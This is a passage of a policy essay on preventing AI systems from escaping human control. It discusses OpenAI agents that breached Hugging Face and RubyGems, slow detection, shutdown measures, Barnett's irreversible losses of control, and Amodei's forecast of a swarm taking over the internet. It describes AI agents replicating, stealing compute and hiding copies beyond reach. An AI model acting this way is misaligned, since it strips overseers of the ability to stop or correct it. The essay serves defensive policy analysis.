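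If OpenAI's staff had decided within 30 minutes on 19 July, they would have saved five hours out of 68 days. Treating the alert of 27 June as an emergency would have saved 22 days. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the agents shortly before they breached Hugging Face, still about two months after the first note. A large part of the delay was the time people needed to understand something they had never seen before, which is the part that preparation shortens least.

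Outsiders can wait even longer to find out. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) describes a Reuters report from September that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a widely used collection of software packages, in May. It also describes agents that turned a German programmers' wiki into a message board, with about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 identities. OpenAI acknowledged this after it became public. The company may have known sooner, but a government relying on public information could not have acted on either incident before it became public.

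Newer models also leave less time to respond. GPT-6 Astra typically took 42.6 hours to get through the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network, and GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4. A security team that needed 24 hours to respond would have been in time to stop a typical run by the older model but not by the newer one.

### What people can't add during a crisis

| Measure | Can people add it during a crisis? | What they need beforehand |
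|---|---|---|
| Revoking a known credential | Yes, in seconds | An account that can revoke it |
| Disconnecting machines at a known site | Yes, in minutes or hours | Someone who can get in and knows which machines to disconnect |
| Limiting outgoing data | Yes, if the equipment is already there | Network equipment that the AI doesn't administer |
| Protected logs | Only for events from then on | Logs that were running before the trouble began |
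| Separate control channel | Rarely | Hardware that staff have installed and tested |
| Hardware records | Only in part | Records of who bought each chip and where it went |
| Legal powers | Sometimes, by adapting an existing law | Usually months or years of legislation |
| Rehearsals | No | Staff time, and permission to interrupt a service |
| Controls built into chips | No | Years of design, manufacture and replacement |

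A company has to install a separate control channel, such as a remote power switch, while everything is working. The switch is useful when nobody can reach the machines in time, and anyone who can reach them to fit one during an emergency can unplug them instead.

Rehearsing a shutdown helps people notice what they have forgotten. If OpenAI had rehearsed one in the spring, it might have discovered that its list of running copies was incomplete.

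Governments can occasionally put existing laws to new uses, as US officials did in June when they used an export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models. But Anthropic was easy to find and obeyed the order. New laws take much longer. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee four months after its introduction, and the European Union's powers over general-purpose models took effect two years after it passed the AI Act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likewise describes political institutions as very slow to act.

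Controls built into chips take the longest to put in place. If engineers need two years to develop and produce chips with such a control, and the number of chips in use then doubles every year, half of all chips would have the control three years from now, and seven eighths would have it in five years. The older chips would still work, though, and a copy of a terabyte model could run on just 13 of them.

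Ordinary security work can be just as slow. Large companies such as Google can strengthen their defences fairly quickly, but the Associated Press reports that patching software and building defences can take years for schools, hospitals and water systems. A copy of an AI system might survive in poorly defended places like these.

### Losses that governments can't reverse

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks when governments would lose the ability to restrain AI development as a whole. This question is broader than whether anyone could shut down a particular system, but many of the same measures matter for both.

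He starts with a plan that he thinks governments could still carry out today. They would ban training runs above a certain size, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and check one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models. The plan becomes much harder once someone trains what he calls a catastrophically dangerous model, because governments would then have to control inference too, which needs far fewer chips than training. His term includes models that could help to build something catastrophic, or that someone could modify to do so.

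Barnett describes 15 ways to lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how reversible each would be.

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI, or models that become dangerous when people run them for longer; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing an AI that can run without people |
| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread across many small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
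| Reversible | Ways to fool chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; countries refusing inspections; weak enforcement |

These ratings are Barnett's judgements, but the pattern is plausible. Countries that refuse inspections can change their minds, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they let each other inspect nuclear sites, but nobody can make researchers forget a more efficient way to train a model.

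Even this pattern doesn't give governments a deadline. According to Barnett, estimates of how quickly training becomes more efficient range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If a model needs 100,000 chips to train today, an equally capable one would need about 400 chips after five years at the slow rate, or about 28 chips after two years at the fast rate.

Barnett also argues that governments can't rely on deleting a dangerous model after someone has trained it, because "the verifiable deletion of AI model weights is an unsolved problem." Training creates many copies of the weights, and even perfect logs of them wouldn't prove that none remained. Someone could have recovered the weights through a side-channel attack, which works out a chip's data from physical signals such as its power use. The developer could do this more easily than any outsider. Someone could also have taken a copy before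 inspectors arrived. A country could therefore delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival.

An undeleted copy can't do anything without chips to run on, so many of his recommendations concern hardware. He wants governments to find existing chips, fight smuggling, and require new chips to prove their location before they will work. He also wants them to keep chip-making concentrated in a few places and encourage small buyers to rent computing power over the internet instead of buying chips. His other recommendations are better ways to tell training from inference, mandatory reports of new abilities and incidents, and more information sharing between the United States and China.

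Barnett says these steps would cost relatively little today and would not stop AI development. That seems right for keeping records and reporting incidents, but less convincing for limits on chip sales, which would leave universities and small companies dependent on a few cloud providers.

### A forecast of six to twelve months

Most of these measures would come too late for the emergency that Anthropic's chief executive described on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for the industry to slow down: AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had, in his view, behaved badly enough to cause a catastrophe if they had been more capable. He worried that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), a swarm of such agents could take over "the entire internet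 with a persistent botnet" and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei proposed a plan with three parts:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators such as METR permanent access like that of employees, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
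3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first part immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same within hours, according to Franzen. The evaluators could help most with noticing incidents, since they could spot and report one that the company's staff had explained away. The other two parts would buy time before more dangerous systems arrive. Amodei does not want to stop training, and thinks an extra year or two of work on safety could greatly reduce the risk.

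Many security experts doubted the forecast. In Sabin (2026), *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Greg Notch of the security firm Expel calls the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complains that people can invent endless science-fiction plots if they don't have to explain how one step leads to the next. Numa Dhamani of iVerify points out that the internet's networks and technologies vary so much that a complete takeover would be nearly impossible and very expensive. She also asks what "take over" would mean in practice.

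Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Sabin that an AI swarm needs models and computing power, while an ordinary botnet costs little to run. The provider of a commercial model can cut the swarm off, and a swarm that uses open-weight models still has to pay for compute. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". Compute does limit a swarm, but the swarm could also steal it. Guan and colleagues' experimental worm ran its model on GPUs it had captured.

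John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that a takeover was "completely unrealistic" because the smartest current models need massive data centres to run. Serving millions of customers does require them, but two ordinary servers could hold one copy of a terabyte model. He also said the fear would be more realistic if there were evidence that models could replicate on other systems. Palisade had published such evidence in May, though with smaller models and poorly defended servers.

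Other experts think a swarm could do great damage without taking over everything. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. No public evidence shows a swarm close to controlling the whole internet, and Amodei's essay gives few details of how it would happen. But copies could get out of reach without controlling the internet, because a few hundred in places that nobody searches would be enough.

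Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. Its principles for legislation include testing, outside evaluators and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, thinks this is too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

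### Burnham's warning

Also on 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching the point where it could build itself without human control. He called this "a dangerous tipping point" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). In a letter published that day to brief him on the risks, the UK AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

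Burnham wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. One aim is for people to be able to tell when an AI is going wrong and step in. The others are openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI away from people who would misuse it.

If Amodei's forecast is right, even a quick agreement could come too late, because countries would still have to turn it into laws and working equipment. Burnham's government also plans to pass a bill requiring essential services and data centres to report serious attacks within 24 hours. That could help other organisations protect themselves, but a copy could be running long before the report was due.

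### The case for waiting

A government that acts early has to decide what level of danger justifies action, and nobody knows what that level should be. Barnett accepts that nobody can say how many untracked chips would be too many or, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. If officials must act before it is too late but can't say when that is, they could justify restricting almost any system at any time.

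They might also prepare for the wrong danger. Amodei thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then could not act as agents or deceive people well enough for researchers to learn much from them. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A pause today could look just as premature in 2029.

Delay can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. If slower progress delayed a treatment that would save 200,000 people a year by six months, about 100,000 people would die as a result. The equipment also costs money, and a company might install a control channel that becomes obsolete before anyone needs it.

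Acting early also gives somebody power. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a critic of the technology industry's manifestos, agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse. But he points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, says that slowing frontier AI development "functions like a moat", protecting the leading companies from competitors.

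Giving the job to governments would not remove this problem. A government that knew where every AI chip was and could switch them all off would have enormous power over companies, researchers and other countries. It would probably keep that power even if the emergency never came.

Smaller failures might give people time to learn what works. After the Morris worm in 1988, the US Defense Department's research agency funded the first computer emergency response team. The Hugging Face break-in did little economic damage, but it led OpenAI to pause training and rewrite its emergency procedures. Altman, who had long favoured rapid progress, said afterwards that companies might have to slow down so that society could "harden", as reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If AI systems fail often and mildly before they fail badly, people will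 soon know much more about which controls are worth building and will waste less money on the others.

### Finding out afterwards

People can learn from a failure only if they notice it and can still fix what went wrong. Suppose AI systems will have five serious failures, and each has a 10% chance of putting a system permanently beyond human control. The chance that none of them does so is about 59%. If people learn so well that each failure is half as likely as the last to be irreversible, the chance rises to about 82%. Even then, the first failure accounts for more than half of the remaining risk, because it comes before anyone has learned anything.

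More capable models could also make each failure worse than the last. People would learn only from the systems they caught. If a copy escaped and hid well, nobody would know to study it, and a year with undetected copies would look the same as a year without incidents.

Barnett advises governments to act before they have clear signals, because they may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. It might look like an ordinary file transfer of a hundred gigabytes, which servers at AI companies often send. An investigator might work out only months later that no one could have stopped every copy after that transfer.

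This reply doesn't justify every early measure. If people can't see the threshold in advance, they also can't show that a particular restriction is necessary, and a mistaken pause could do far more harm than buying unnecessary equipment. The case for acting early is much stronger for measures that are cheap and useful even if no AI ever tries to escape. Protected logs, emergency keys and practice shutdowns, for example, also help against human hackers and ordinary software faults.

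Governments can also develop a control without deciding to use it. In an open letter that appears in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked for something close to this. They wanted the US government to support work on the technical and political tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A government could do the same with chip controls by paying for prototypes and letting outsiders attack them, and decide later whether to require them in every chip. That could shorten the lead time by a year or two. It would also make the controls easier to misuse, so legislators would need to settle who may use them, and on what evidence, before the chips go on sale.
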